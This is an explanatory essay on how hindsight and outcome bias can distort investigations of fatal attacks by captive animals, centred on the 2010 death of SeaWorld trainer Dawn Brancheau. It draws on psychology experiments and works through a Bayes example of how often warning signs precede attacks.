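# Hindsight bias in investigations of attacks by captive animals

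## What happens after a handler is killed

Wild animals in zoos, marine parks and sanctuaries occasionally kill the people who look after them. Investigators, employers and journalists then review the animal's behaviour and often find warning signs. People who know the outcome of an event tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, and this hindsight bias could distort the findings. How much it does so is hard to judge without looking at particular deaths. Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld in Orlando, Florida, died in front of an audience, and the record of her death is unusually full. It includes police interviews, part of a visitor's video, and sworn testimony from a nine-day hearing.

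### The death of Dawn Brancheau

On 24 February 2010 Brancheau, who was 40 and held the highest trainer grade below management, was working with Tilikum, a male orca (killer whale) about 22 feet long and 12,000 pounds. The show, "Dine with Shamu", was beside an open-air restaurant. Judge Ken Welsch gives the fullest account in *Secretary of Labor v. Sea World of Florida, LLC*, his decision for the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission on SeaWorld's challenge to the safety citations that followed.

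The host had already said goodbye to the audience, though some visitors were still watching. Brancheau lay on her back on a slideout, a platform a few inches under the surface, with her head near Tilikum's. He was supposed to copy her by rolling onto his own back. Instead, he took hold of her and pulled her into the pool. Witnesses disagreed about whether he held her by the hair or the arm.

John Topoleski, the show's host and safety spotter, sounded an alarm. He also set off a call-back tone, an underwater signal that SeaWorld's orcas were trained to answer by swimming to a particular part of the pool. Trainers slapped the water, another signal to come away. Tilikum responded to neither signal. Staff tried nets and threw food, and eventually got him into a smaller medical pool. According to Welsch, Tilikum kept hold of the trainer he had seized for about 45 minutes.

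SeaWorld trained its orcas by operant conditioning. Trainers rewarded the behaviour they wanted with fish, ice, Jell-O or a rubdown, and ignored the behaviour they did not want. They used the same method for recall signals. Kelly Flaherty Clark, the park's curator of animal training, testified that the water slap was probably the most heavily rewarded behaviour they had, and that staff rehearsed it constantly. It had also failed two months earlier, when an orca that SeaWorld had leased to Loro Parque, a marine park in Tenerife, killed a trainer.

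SeaWorld divided its trainers' work by depth. Contact with an orca in water above the knee was "waterwork", and contact in shallower water or from the poolside was "drywork". Brancheau was lying in a few inches of water, so she was doing drywork. SeaWorld allowed only drywork in shows with Tilikum, one of three orcas in the pool when a trainer died at a Canadian park in 1991. Drywork still let trainers touch the animal. After Brancheau's death, SeaWorld adopted protected contact for Tilikum, which meant that people worked with him only from behind a barrier or at a set distance. By the time of the hearing in 2011, its trainers stayed ten feet from him, and behind plexiglass in some shows. The company had also suspended waterwork in shows with all its orcas.

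At that hearing, SeaWorld employees testified repeatedly that Tilikum had given no precursor, the company's word for a behaviour that indicates what an animal will do next. They also testified that Brancheau had followed every protocol. Topoleski had already told detectives that she did nothing to agitate the orca, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report issued on SeaWorld Orlando trainer’s orca death* (2010).

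### Who investigates, and what each must establish

The police investigate first. Homicide detectives from the Orange County Sheriff's Office interviewed staff and visitors to find out whether anyone had committed a crime. Their early information was poor. On the day of the death, a spokesman for the office said the trainer seemed to have slipped or fallen into the tank (Los Angeles Times, 2010), although a visitor had described the orca shooting out of the water and seizing her.

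A medical examiner has to establish what caused the death and whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate. The examiner in Brancheau's case found that she died of drowning and traumatic injuries, and ruled the death an accident. CBS News' *SeaWorld Trainer Died of Drowning, Trauma* adds that the examiner detected no drugs in her body. In other places, a coroner may hold an inquest with a jury. British Columbia did so for the 1991 death, and one juror, the orca researcher David Duffus, later testified for the US government against SeaWorld.

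The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) looks at the employer. Its general duty clause requires a workplace free from "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious injury, and it applies where OSHA has no specific rule, as it had none for work with orcas. The judges in the D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), who upheld Welsch's ruling against the company, restated the four things that the government has to prove:

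- an activity at the workplace presented a hazard to an employee;
- the employer or its industry recognised it as a hazard;
- the hazard caused, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm;
- a feasible means existed to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

Several bodies regulate US zoos, but none is responsible for safety as a whole, according to Coyne's law review note *Orcas, and Tigers, and Painted Dogs, Oh My!* The Department of Agriculture licenses exhibitors under the Animal Welfare Act, which concerns the treatment of animals. The department also requires enough distance or barriers between the animals and the public, but does not specify how much is enough. A zoo official whom Coyne quotes said public safety was the responsibility of Fish and Wildlife officials but doubted that they examined enclosures in detail. Accrediting bodies such as the Association of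 Zoos and Aquariums inspect their members against their own standards, but membership is voluntary, and Coyne cites a count of 223 accredited institutions among some 2,600 that exhibit animals.

The park also carries out its own inquiry. SeaWorld usually wrote an incident report, an internal record of an occasion when an orca did not behave as expected. According to Flaherty Clark, a report covered the behaviour that led up to the event, the surroundings, the trainer's history with that animal and their last session together, then broke the event down into each signal and response. Supervisors added comments and sent the report to the other parks. SeaWorld wrote no such report on Brancheau's death, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's judge, though its chief executive promised a review of all operating procedures.

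Each of these inquiries starts from a death and works backwards. OSHA sent its inspector to the Orlando park because of news coverage, and it had never inspected the park before. Coyne argues that this is typical, and that inspectors learn what is wrong with an exhibit only when someone dies there. The death can also serve as evidence. Welsch held that Brancheau's death was sufficient to prove that close contact with orcas was a hazard and that the hazard was likely to kill. The reasoning is sound on those two points, since one death does show that an orca can kill a trainer in a few inches of water. But the death alone cannot show that some earlier movement of the animal was a warning. To establish that, an investigator would need to know how often the same movement had not been followed by an attack, and nobody takes witness statements about sessions in which the trainer was unharmed.

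### What SeaWorld meant by a precursor

SeaWorld expected its trainers to see trouble coming. Flaherty Clark testified that the company put a great deal of training into people before they ever worked with an orca, and that she expected them to recognise "any kind of precursor to an unwanted killer whale behavior". The hearing defined a precursor as a behaviour indicating that a predictable behaviour will happen next. Among those that might come before aggression, according to the testimony, were these:

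- putting the head down;
- avoiding eye contact with the trainer;
- opening the eyes wider;
- vocalising;
- opening the mouth towards another animal;
- turning sideways;
- pulling away from the trainer;
- arching the back;
- slapping the tail or the pectoral flippers;
- changing the pace or the rotation of an approach.

Orcas do most of these things anyway. They vocalise to one another, change speed and slap the water with their tails in the wild as well as in captivity. An orca that rolls onto its back on request, as Brancheau wanted Tilikum to do, has to turn sideways on the way. The list as Welsch records it also does not specify how long an orca must look away, or how many of the behaviours must occur together, before a trainer should stop the session.

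The word "precursor" is used in two senses. By the definition, a precursor shows what *will* happen, but the list is of behaviours after which an orca *may* become aggressive, and the D.C. Circuit also described precursors in that weaker way. A trainer who applied the strong meaning would leave the pool at every tail slap. With the weak meaning, she has to decide within seconds, in front of an audience, whether each behaviour matters. An honest witness who says "there was no precursor" can therefore mean either that Tilikum did nothing on the list or that he did nothing that looked unusual to an experienced observer.

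### Three accounts of the same death

Within two days of the attack, people were explaining it in three incompatible ways, all of which are common after a handler is killed. A handler here means anyone whose work brings them close to a captive animal, such as a keeper, trainer or owner.

One explanation is that there were warning signs. The Los Angeles Times' *New details emerge in death of SeaWorld Orlando trainer in orca incident* (2010) quoted a Brazilian couple who said the orcas appeared agitated on the day of the death. The couple had one earlier visit for comparison, when they watched the orcas perform two days before. Kelly Vickery, who had been at the noon show, gave a stronger account in an Associated Press report published by ABC7, *Whale that killed its trainer won't be isolated*. She said that the orcas had swum rapidly round the tank and that the trainers themselves had said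 the animals "were having an off day". If the trainers did say this, it is valuable evidence because they said it before the death. But the account comes from a visitor who spoke afterwards, and an "off day" sounds like something the trainers had seen before and got through safely.

SeaWorld's staff maintained that there were no signs. Chuck Tompkins, who oversaw animal training across the company's parks, disputed Vickery's recollection and said that nothing had seemed abnormal with any of the orcas. ABC News' *SeaWorld Curator* (2010) reported that he told an interviewer on the morning after the death that Brancheau had just finished "a very good session" with Tilikum. He and his colleagues had far more experience of these animals than any visitor, but they also worked for the company whose procedures were in question. Saying that Tilikum gave no warning protects Brancheau's reputation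 and perhaps the company's, but it also undermines a safety system that relied on trainers to read warnings. Tompkins seems to have recognised this problem. He told the Associated Press that SeaWorld liked to think it knew what an animal was doing 99.9 per cent of the time, "but this is one of those times we just don't know."

The remaining explanation is that the handler erred. Thad Lacinak, a former head trainer at SeaWorld, told a Florida television station that the protocol in his time was to keep away from Tilikum's mouth while lying on the slideout, and that Brancheau's ponytail had apparently drifted within the orca's reach. The Los Angeles Times' *Colleagues, family remember SeaWorld trainer Dawn Brancheau* (2010) added that he was quick to call her an excellent trainer. His account is hard to reconcile with the later testimony that she broke no protocol. Her exercise involved lying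 down with her head close to Tilikum's, so either the rule had changed since Lacinak's day or the exercise broke it, and in the second case the fault would not have been hers alone.

The visitors, Tompkins and Lacinak all knew how the session had ended when they spoke. None of them could settle whether someone watching Tilikum that day, without knowing what was coming, could have told his behaviour apart from similar behaviour on the many days when nothing happened, which is the question that matters for the next handler.

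### How rare these deaths are

The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics counted four fatal attacks at US zoos between 2011 and 2017, according to *Deadly Lion Attack Highlights Zoo Worker Safety* (Rolfsen, 2019). The count begins the year after Brancheau died and leaves out attacks that handlers survived. Not every fatal attack depends on how a handler read the animal's mood. Rolfsen's article concerns a 22-year-old whom a lion killed at a North Carolina sanctuary in December 2018 while she was cleaning an enclosure that was supposed to be empty.

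The numbers are smaller still for orcas. Judge Welsch of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission knew of four human deaths worldwide in which captive orcas were implicated, and of none involving wild orcas. An orca named Tilikum was in the pool for three of the four deaths. In one of these, a man got into Tilikum's tank at night in 1999, and Welsch did not think the evidence showed what part, if any, Tilikum played in his death.

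These few deaths occurred amid a great deal of uneventful work. At the time of the hearing, the Orlando park had seven orcas, and each generally performed in two to seven shows a day. Even at two shows a day all year, that makes about 5,000 appearances annually at one park. This count excludes feeding, medical care, training and play, which took up much more of the trainers' time than shows did.

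A warning sign is any behaviour that someone interprets, at the time or afterwards, as evidence of a coming attack. SeaWorld's precursors are warning signs that the company listed in advance and taught to its staff. A warning sign that is not followed by an attack is a false alarm.

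## Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias distorts people's view of how predictable an attack was. Knowing that the attack ended in a death can also make them think worse of the decisions that led up to it, which is outcome bias. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A critic of SeaWorld could accept that nobody could have predicted what Tilikum did on 24 February 2010 and still condemn the decision to let Brancheau lie beside him, for no better reason than that she died. (There were better reasons, such as the trainer's death in 1991, and a critic who relied on those would not be showing outcome bias.)

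Roese and Vohs's 2012 review, *Hindsight Bias*, defines hindsight bias as a gap between how predictable an event seems once people know that it happened and how predictable it seemed beforehand. A single judgment made after an attack therefore cannot reveal the bias. The Brazilian couple who visited SeaWorld said that the orcas appeared agitated on the day Brancheau died, but nobody had asked them about the orcas before the attack, so it is not possible to tell whether her death affected their impression.

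Researchers measure hindsight bias in two ways. They can ask people for a forecast and, after the event, ask them to recall what they forecast. Or they can give two groups the same description of a situation, tell only one group how it ended, and ask both how likely that ending was.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

People who know an outcome may misremember having predicted it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes a test of this by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth. In early 1972, just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened,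 and lower ones to events they believed had not. A trainer who recalled feeling uneasy about Tilikum on the morning of the attack might be making the same mistake, and only a note written before the session could show whether the memory was accurate. SeaWorld's incident reports would not help, because staff wrote them after something had gone wrong.

People may also come to feel that the event had to happen. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, report that this sense of inevitability is stronger when people have a meaningful explanation for the outcome. People can easily find an explanation when a six-ton animal kept in a pool kills someone beside it.

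The remaining part of the bias is a sense of foreseeability, the belief that one saw the event coming or could have. Unlike inevitability, it concerns the judge's own ability to predict. This sense of foreseeability can fall after a bad outcome. Groß and Bayen describe an experiment in which people who had made a risky, fictitious share purchase rated their loss as less foreseeable after it happened than before. An earlier study of a factory found less hindsight bias among workers who had lost their jobs than among those who had kept them. The usual explanation is that believing they didn't see it coming protects people from blaming themselves for something partly in their control. Other studies have found more hindsight bias after painful outcomes, so foreseeability does not always fall.

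Hindsight bias matters for the evidence about Brancheau because her colleagues had good reason to feel responsible for her death. Chuck Tompkins and other SeaWorld staff said that Tilikum had given no sign that he would attack. They may have been right, but they also knew the outcome, and that knowledge could have led a visitor to see warnings everywhere and a colleague to see none.

Psychologists disagree about how the three parts fit together. Roese and Vohs arrange them as a hierarchy with memory distortion at the bottom, then inevitability, then foreseeability, so that someone who believes "I knew it would happen" will tend to believe that it had to happen. They concede that the evidence for this arrangement is sparse. Groß and Bayen follow a rival account in which the parts are independent and each can occur alone. On either account, a keeper can think without contradiction that a tiger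 was bound to attack somebody one day and that nobody could have told which day. Whether an attack was bound to happen and whether the handler could have foreseen it are therefore separate questions for an investigator.

### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff had students at two Israeli universities each read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage, from a history book, described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. According to the passage, the Gurkas had only some 12,000 men but fought bravely on ground that suited them, the British troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two people in psychotherapy. Each passage came with four possible endings.

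One group read the passage alone. Four other groups read it with an added final sentence that presented one of the four endings as true. Only one ending had occurred, so Fischhoff deceived three of these four groups. Everyone then estimated the probability of each ending and rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the passage had been to the result.

For the Gurka war, with 20 English-speaking students in each group, the average estimates were as follows:

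| Ending | Students who did not know the ending | Students who believed this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, each with four possible endings. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, with a range of 3.6 to 23.4. False endings had this effect as well as true ones. Only 2.1 per cent of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100 per cent. Fischhoff called the tendency "creeping determinism", to distinguish it from the philosophical belief that everything that happens has to happen.

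The relevance ratings bear more closely on warning signs. Hebrew-speaking students who did not know how the war ended gave the officers' slowness to learn caution an average relevance of 4.28 out of 7, compared with 5.78 among those who believed that the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkas had won. A reader who believes the British won can fit this slowness into a story in which the officers learned from their early defeats, but a reader who believes the Gurkas won cannot. Fischhoff found that relevance ratings depended on the reported outcome in every version of the experiment. He quoted the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about the intelligence that preceded the attack on Pearl Harbor that a signal is always "crystal clear" after the event but obscure before it, when it has several conflicting meanings. Similarly, an orca's change of pace might precede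 an attack, a dive, or nothing significant.

These results alone do not prove that the students made a mistake, because the question asked them to judge in the light of the passage, and for most of them the passage included the ending. Fischhoff therefore ran the experiment again with 80 new students, all of whom read an ending, and asked them to answer as if they did not know what had happened. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they still gave the reported ending a higher probability than the students in the earlier experiment who had not known it. The average excess was 9.2 percentage points, which was not significantly smaller than the original 10.8. The ending they were supposed to ignore also influenced their relevance ratings.

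In another version, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending overestimated the probability that the others would have assigned to it in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. An accident investigator faces the same task of working out how the situation looked to a handler who did not know that she was about to die.

Fischhoff concluded that people are largely unaware of how knowing an outcome affects their judgment. His results support a slightly weaker claim, which he also states, that people either do not notice the effect or notice it and cannot undo it. In either case, an investigator's sincere assurance that he has put the outcome out of his mind is worth little. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, telling people about the bias has no discernible effect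 on it, although helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce it.

### Learning from an outcome

The trainers who kept ten feet from Tilikum after 2010 were right to use hindsight. Roese and Vohs distinguish this from bias by the purpose for which the new knowledge is used. In their example, a patient sues her doctor for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A later X-ray shows the tumour plainly. Her present doctor should use the later X-ray to treat her, but it is unreasonable to use it to judge what the earlier doctor ought to have seen.

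An outcome can also justify a new opinion about the past. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four wars indistinguishable from the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkas won. When the judge hears that they won a fifth, he can properly raise his estimate of their chances above 50 per cent; a simple count would now give three in five. He might also learn that some fact in the description, such as the climate, mattered more than he had supposed. Similarly, Brancheau's death was a reason to think that lying next to Tilikum had been more dangerous than SeaWorld believed. If Tilikum had behaved oddly beforehand, her death would also be some reason to take that behaviour more seriously in future. But it would be a mistake to assume that Brancheau already had the revised estimate when she lay down on the slideout.

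Hindsight bias and learning may be hard to separate, because both start when people absorb a new fact. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, note that some researchers regard the bias as a natural by-product of learning, but that surprisingly little research bears directly on the relation between the two. More recent evidence supports the idea. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) set out to repeat a 2023 experiment in which people estimated quantities and then learned some of the true values. The 2023 participants remembered their old estimates as more accurate than they had been, and their estimates for new objects also improved. On this evidence, a trainer who sincerely says "I always thought he was dangerous" after an attack could have learned something true about the animal while misremembering what she used to think.

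Hindsight bias can also prevent learning. Fischhoff argues that people revise their beliefs when events surprise them, so someone who finds the past unsurprising has little reason to revise them. SeaWorld relied on trainers to read precursors. An investigator who decided that Brancheau had missed obvious precursors in Tilikum's behavior could leave that system in place and recommend more attentive trainers. One who accepted that Brancheau, an expert, had seen nothing alarming would have to ask whether it was safe to depend on reading the animal at all. Fischhoff considers it unfair and self-defeating to blame people for errors in a fallible system without admitting that the system is fallible.

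### How well the finding has held up

Most of Fischhoff's groups had between 13 and 22 members, few by present standards. Two teams have since pooled the results of many experiments on hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of .17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more probable, which they called small. They also found that "almanac" questions, which ask for general knowledge such as the distance between two cities, can produce unusually large effects. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary.

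The two pooled effects are similar in size. If the groups are of equal size, a correlation of .17 is equivalent to a d of about 0.35, close to the other pooled figure of 0.39. A d of 0.39 means that roughly 65 per cent of people who know the outcome will rate it as more probable than the average person who does not, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Fischhoff's own figure was slightly over 70 per cent.

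Both pooled averages are probably somewhat too high, because studies that find nothing often go unpublished, and 83 of the 95 studies in the later analysis were published. Larger replications of the original experiment are therefore a useful check. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists three, one successful and two failed.

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully repeated the experiment in which people answer as though they did not know the outcome. They found an effect of 0.60 with 890 participants. In a separate study of 608 people, they repeated a later experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff and found an effect of 0.40.

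Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Chen and colleagues' experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a favourable analysis after seeing the data. They found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons in an analysis separate from the main test, the effect was 0.12. The reported 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided around 0.12 and may contain a misprint. If it is correct, it excludes zero, and the study found a small bias.

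The other failure on the list, by Pinto (2024), probably adds little because it may report the same data as Seda and colleagues. Both studies examined depressive symptoms alongside hindsight bias, and their main results are worded almost identically.

Chance could account for part of the gap between Chen's result and Seda's. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly among five groups, as Fischhoff did, each group had about 86 members. By a standard calculation, a comparison between two groups of that size would detect an effect of 0.39 only about 70% of the time, but an effect of 0.60 almost every time. The Brazilian result is therefore evidence against a bias as large as the one Chen and colleagues measured. The populations also differed, and a short passage about a remote war may interest some readers more than others. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

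Weighted by the number of participants, the two replications average about 0.44, close to the figure that Guilbault and colleagues obtained. So 0.4 is a reasonable guess for experiments of this kind, though the effect may be close to nothing in some conditions and well above 0.4 in others. A bias of this size is enough to make an ambiguous movement by an animal look more ominous than it did at the time, but it doesn't justify dismissing every reported warning as hindsight. Someone who says that an attack was "obvious" may be exaggerating a sign that a careful observer could have noticed.

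### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias is an error in judging how probable an outcome was, but outcome bias can occur even when the judge is told the probability. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 descriptions of medical decisions and asked how good each decision was. In some, a man of 55 with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. Either he or his physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded or failed. The students rated the decision more highly when the operation succeeded, although whoever made it had the same information either way.

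*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online. Baron and Hershey's students had seen both the successful and the failed versions, and some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. In the new study each person saw only one version, as people do in real life. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Even among participants who said the outcome should not be considered, it was 0.64, with a wide margin of error. Outcome bias therefore has stronger support from recent large experiments than hindsight bias does, at least for decisions about risky operations.

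An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision if the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. A death during a show, for example, might lead an inspector to look for and find a rule that the trainer had broken. In the heart patient's case, however, the reader already has all the relevant facts, so the outcome adds nothing. The comparable case for a handler is a routine that she has carried out many times with the same animal, under the same rules and with the same chance of injury. If observers thought the routine sensible before she was attacked, the attack is a poor reason to call it reckless. The routine might have been reckless all along, but showing that requires an argument about the risk, which would have been just as good before the attack.

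### Two studies of medical incidents

In medical inquiries, as in inquiries into animal attacks, an investigator reads a file, knows that somebody was harmed, and has to judge the people who made decisions beforehand.

Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave several groups of doctors the same account of a real psychiatric case, taken from the National Health Service's published investigations of homicides in England, and asked them to discuss the risks. Halfway through, they told each group one of three endings: the patient had killed someone, the patient had died by suicide, or nothing had happened.

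The doctors read the case differently after learning the outcome, although they did not change their minds about how they would have managed the patient. Those who learned of a homicide picked out parts of the letter about risk to others that they had given less attention before. Those who learned of a suicide said they had been oversensitive to the risk to others. Those who learned that there had been no incident thought much better of the original management plan than they had before. This is Fischhoff's shift in relevance, here in professionals reading a realistic document. The evidence is thin, because the results are preliminary and come from an analysis of group discussions among ten participants, without measurements or a comparison group that never learned an outcome.

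Before they knew any ending, the doctors had already identified a potential for serious harm, particularly to other people, and thought the record supported admission to hospital. Hindsight therefore did not create the danger signs. But the record was equally compatible with all three endings, and in the version where nothing happened, the signs were a false alarm. The study cannot show how often such patients go on to kill, and the researchers had asked the doctors to look for risk in a case that came from a collection of homicides. It does show that danger signs can be present without indicating what will happen.

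Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, examined outcome bias on a larger scale. Their 212 participants included 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 people with expertise in patient safety or investigations. Each read three invented incidents (a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose) together with the findings of an investigation. The researchers varied only what became of the patient, who suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. Participants then rated the incidents from 1 to 5:

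| Average rating | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsibility | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Avoidability | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |

Participants held staff more responsible when the patient died, though the difference was only about a quarter of a point. Severity had a larger effect on whether they thought the incident was worth investigating. More participants also recommended punishing staff after a death. Among the safety experts, the number rose from 6 of 41 when there was little or no harm to 10 of 41 when the patient died. The experts blamed staff less than the public did overall, but the outcome still affected their judgments.

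Ratings of avoidability, by contrast, were high regardless of severity. Lea and colleagues suggest that hindsight bias might explain this, but acknowledge that they did not examine it specifically. Their design could not test the explanation, because every participant knew that something had gone wrong and had read an investigation's account of the causes. Nobody judged the same situation without knowing that an incident would follow. The ratings show only that, once people know of an error, a worse injury does not make them think the error was easier to avoid.

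If people react to captive animals in the same way, they will blame a trainer less if an orca drags her under and releases her than if she drowns after the same sequence of events. Her employer will also face less pressure to find out why it happened if she survives, although investigators could learn as much from either incident about the orca's behaviour before it seized her.

### Applying the findings to animal attacks

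None of these experiments involved an animal attack, so applying them to one is an inference. It is a reasonable inference because researchers have found hindsight bias in fields as different as medicine, politics, sport and accounting, and, in experiments on legal liability, in judgments of whether an accident was foreseeable. Investigators of animal attacks also perform much the same task as the participants, since they read or hear an account of the events before an attack and try to imagine not knowing the outcome.

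Some features of these inquiries could make the bias weaker. Fischhoff's students read a few sentences about strangers, whereas SeaWorld's curators had worked with Tilikum for years and could compare the day of the attack with hundreds of others. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task affects the size of the bias. Unlike the students, witnesses also have something to lose, and a threat to a person's reputation or conscience can make an event seem less foreseeable to them as well as more.

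Hindsight bias might be stronger for attacks because they are rare. In Fischhoff's data, the less likely an ending seemed to people who had not been told it, the more the odds rose among people who had. But even the least likely ending had an average probability of 6.3 per cent among people who had not been told it. An orca park can put on thousands of performances a year without a death, so the chance of a fatal attack in any one of them is far smaller than any probability he tested. Nobody has measured how much a report of such a rare event distorts what people think they would have expected.

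## When a behaviour counts as a warning sign

Hindsight bias can make an animal's ordinary movement look like a warning sign after a death, but some movements may be real warning signs. Investigators can tell the difference by comparing what animals do before attacks with what they do at other times.

### Signals and noise

The best-known account of this problem is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which examines why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States even though it had been decoding Japanese cables. Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, concluded that officials had plenty of "signals", reports that correctly pointed to the attack, but could not tell them from the "noise" of mistaken and conflicting reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study* quotes her view that the country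 had never had "so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy". According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, some of that intelligence suggested Pearl Harbor as a possible target, but other reports suggested Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines.

Fischhoff has written that Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his doctoral research on hindsight bias. He credits her with showing how the bias led people to blame Admiral Kimmel, the Navy's commander there, and President Roosevelt for missing signals buried in noise.

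The same difficulty came up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In an August 1999 paper, intelligence staff at the Federal Aviation Administration had listed a suicide hijacking among several scenarios and judged it unlikely. Richard Clarke, who chaired the government's Counterterrorism Security Group, testified that a warning about such a hijacking would have been one more speculative theory. He estimated that there had been tens of thousands of warnings about terrorist threats, and probably hundreds of thousands, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*. Anyone who reads the 1999 paper today knows which scenario to look at because the attacks have happened.

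Wohlstetter's history uses "signal" and "noise" as metaphors. An investigator of animal attacks can, at least in principle, use rates instead, because trainers repeat the same kind of session with the same animals thousands of times.

### Four quantities

The usefulness of a warning sign depends on four quantities:

- the base rate, which is the share of all sessions in which an attack happens;
- the hit rate, which is the share of attacks that the sign precedes;
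- the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sessions without an attack in which the sign appears anyway;
- the lead time, which is the interval between the sign and the attack.

People who look back on an attack mostly talk about the hit rate, which is the share of attacks that a behaviour preceded ("He was vocalising before he grabbed her"). A behaviour can have a high hit rate just because it is common. Orcas surface to breathe before every attack, so surfacing has a hit rate of 100 per cent, but it is useless as a warning because they also surface in every other session.

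The likelihood ratio corrects for this by dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate. It measures how many times as often the sign appears before attacks as on uneventful occasions. Surfacing has a likelihood ratio of 1, so seeing it doesn't change the estimated risk of an attack. A sign with a ratio above 1 raises that estimate, and one with a ratio below 1 lowers it.

How worried to be also depends on the base rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two most simply when it uses odds. Odds compare the occasions when something happens with those when it does not, so a probability of 1 in 10 is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

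**odds of an attack, given the sign = odds of an attack in any session × likelihood ratio**

In its usual form, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack, given the sign, as the hit rate times the base rate, divided by the overall frequency of the sign. The probability of no attack, given the sign, is the false-alarm rate times the share of sessions without an attack, divided by the same frequency. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels the frequency of the sign and leaves the formula above. Converting the odds to a probability gives the predictive value, the share of the sign's appearances that come before an attack.

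A warning sign is useful only if it appears early enough for people to act on it, and the formula does not include this lead time. A sign that appears a second before an orca bites may have a very high likelihood ratio but come too late to prevent injury.

### A worked example

The following illustrative example uses two totals that SeaWorld's Chuck Tompkins gave at the hearing on Dawn Brancheau's death: 1.6 million sessions with orcas over 22 years, and 12 injuries to trainers. The base rate is therefore about 1 injury in 133,000 sessions. The hit rate and false-alarm rate in the example are invented, because nobody has measured either for any of SeaWorld's precursors.

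Suppose a sign precedes 90 per cent of attacks and appears in 1 per cent of other sessions. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.01, which is 90. Multiplying the prior odds of an attack, 1 to 133,000, by 90 gives odds of about 1 to 1,480. So even a sign this strong would come before an attack in only about 1 of every 1,500 appearances.

Counting sessions gives the same answer. The sign would appear before about 11 of the 12 attacks (90 per cent) and in 16,000 of the 1.6 million other sessions (1 per cent). Over 22 years, that is about 730 alarms a year across the company's parks, or two a day. An attack would follow one of these alarms about once every two years.

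For 1 in 10 appearances of the sign to precede an attack, with the hit rate still at 90 per cent, there could be only about 97 false alarms in the 22 years. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 sessions to about 1 in 16,500. SeaWorld's parks wrote 100 incident reports in the same period, so the sign would have to appear without an attack about as rarely as trainers saw something they thought worth reporting.

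The totals themselves are uncertain. SeaWorld claimed "more than 2 million separate interactions" in a 2010 statement that the trade magazine ISHN published. Judge Welsch of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission also noted three serious cases that Tompkins's 12 injuries left out: an injury at Loro Parque in 2007, the death there in 2009, and Brancheau's own. (His decision is inconsistent about the 2009 death, which he includes among the 12 on one page and excludes in a footnote.) Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

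| Change to the example | Appearances of the sign for each attack it precedes |
|---|---|
| None | 1,480 |
| 2 million sessions, not 1.6 million | 1,850 |
| 15 attacks, not 12 | 1,190 |
| The sign precedes every attack | 1,330 |
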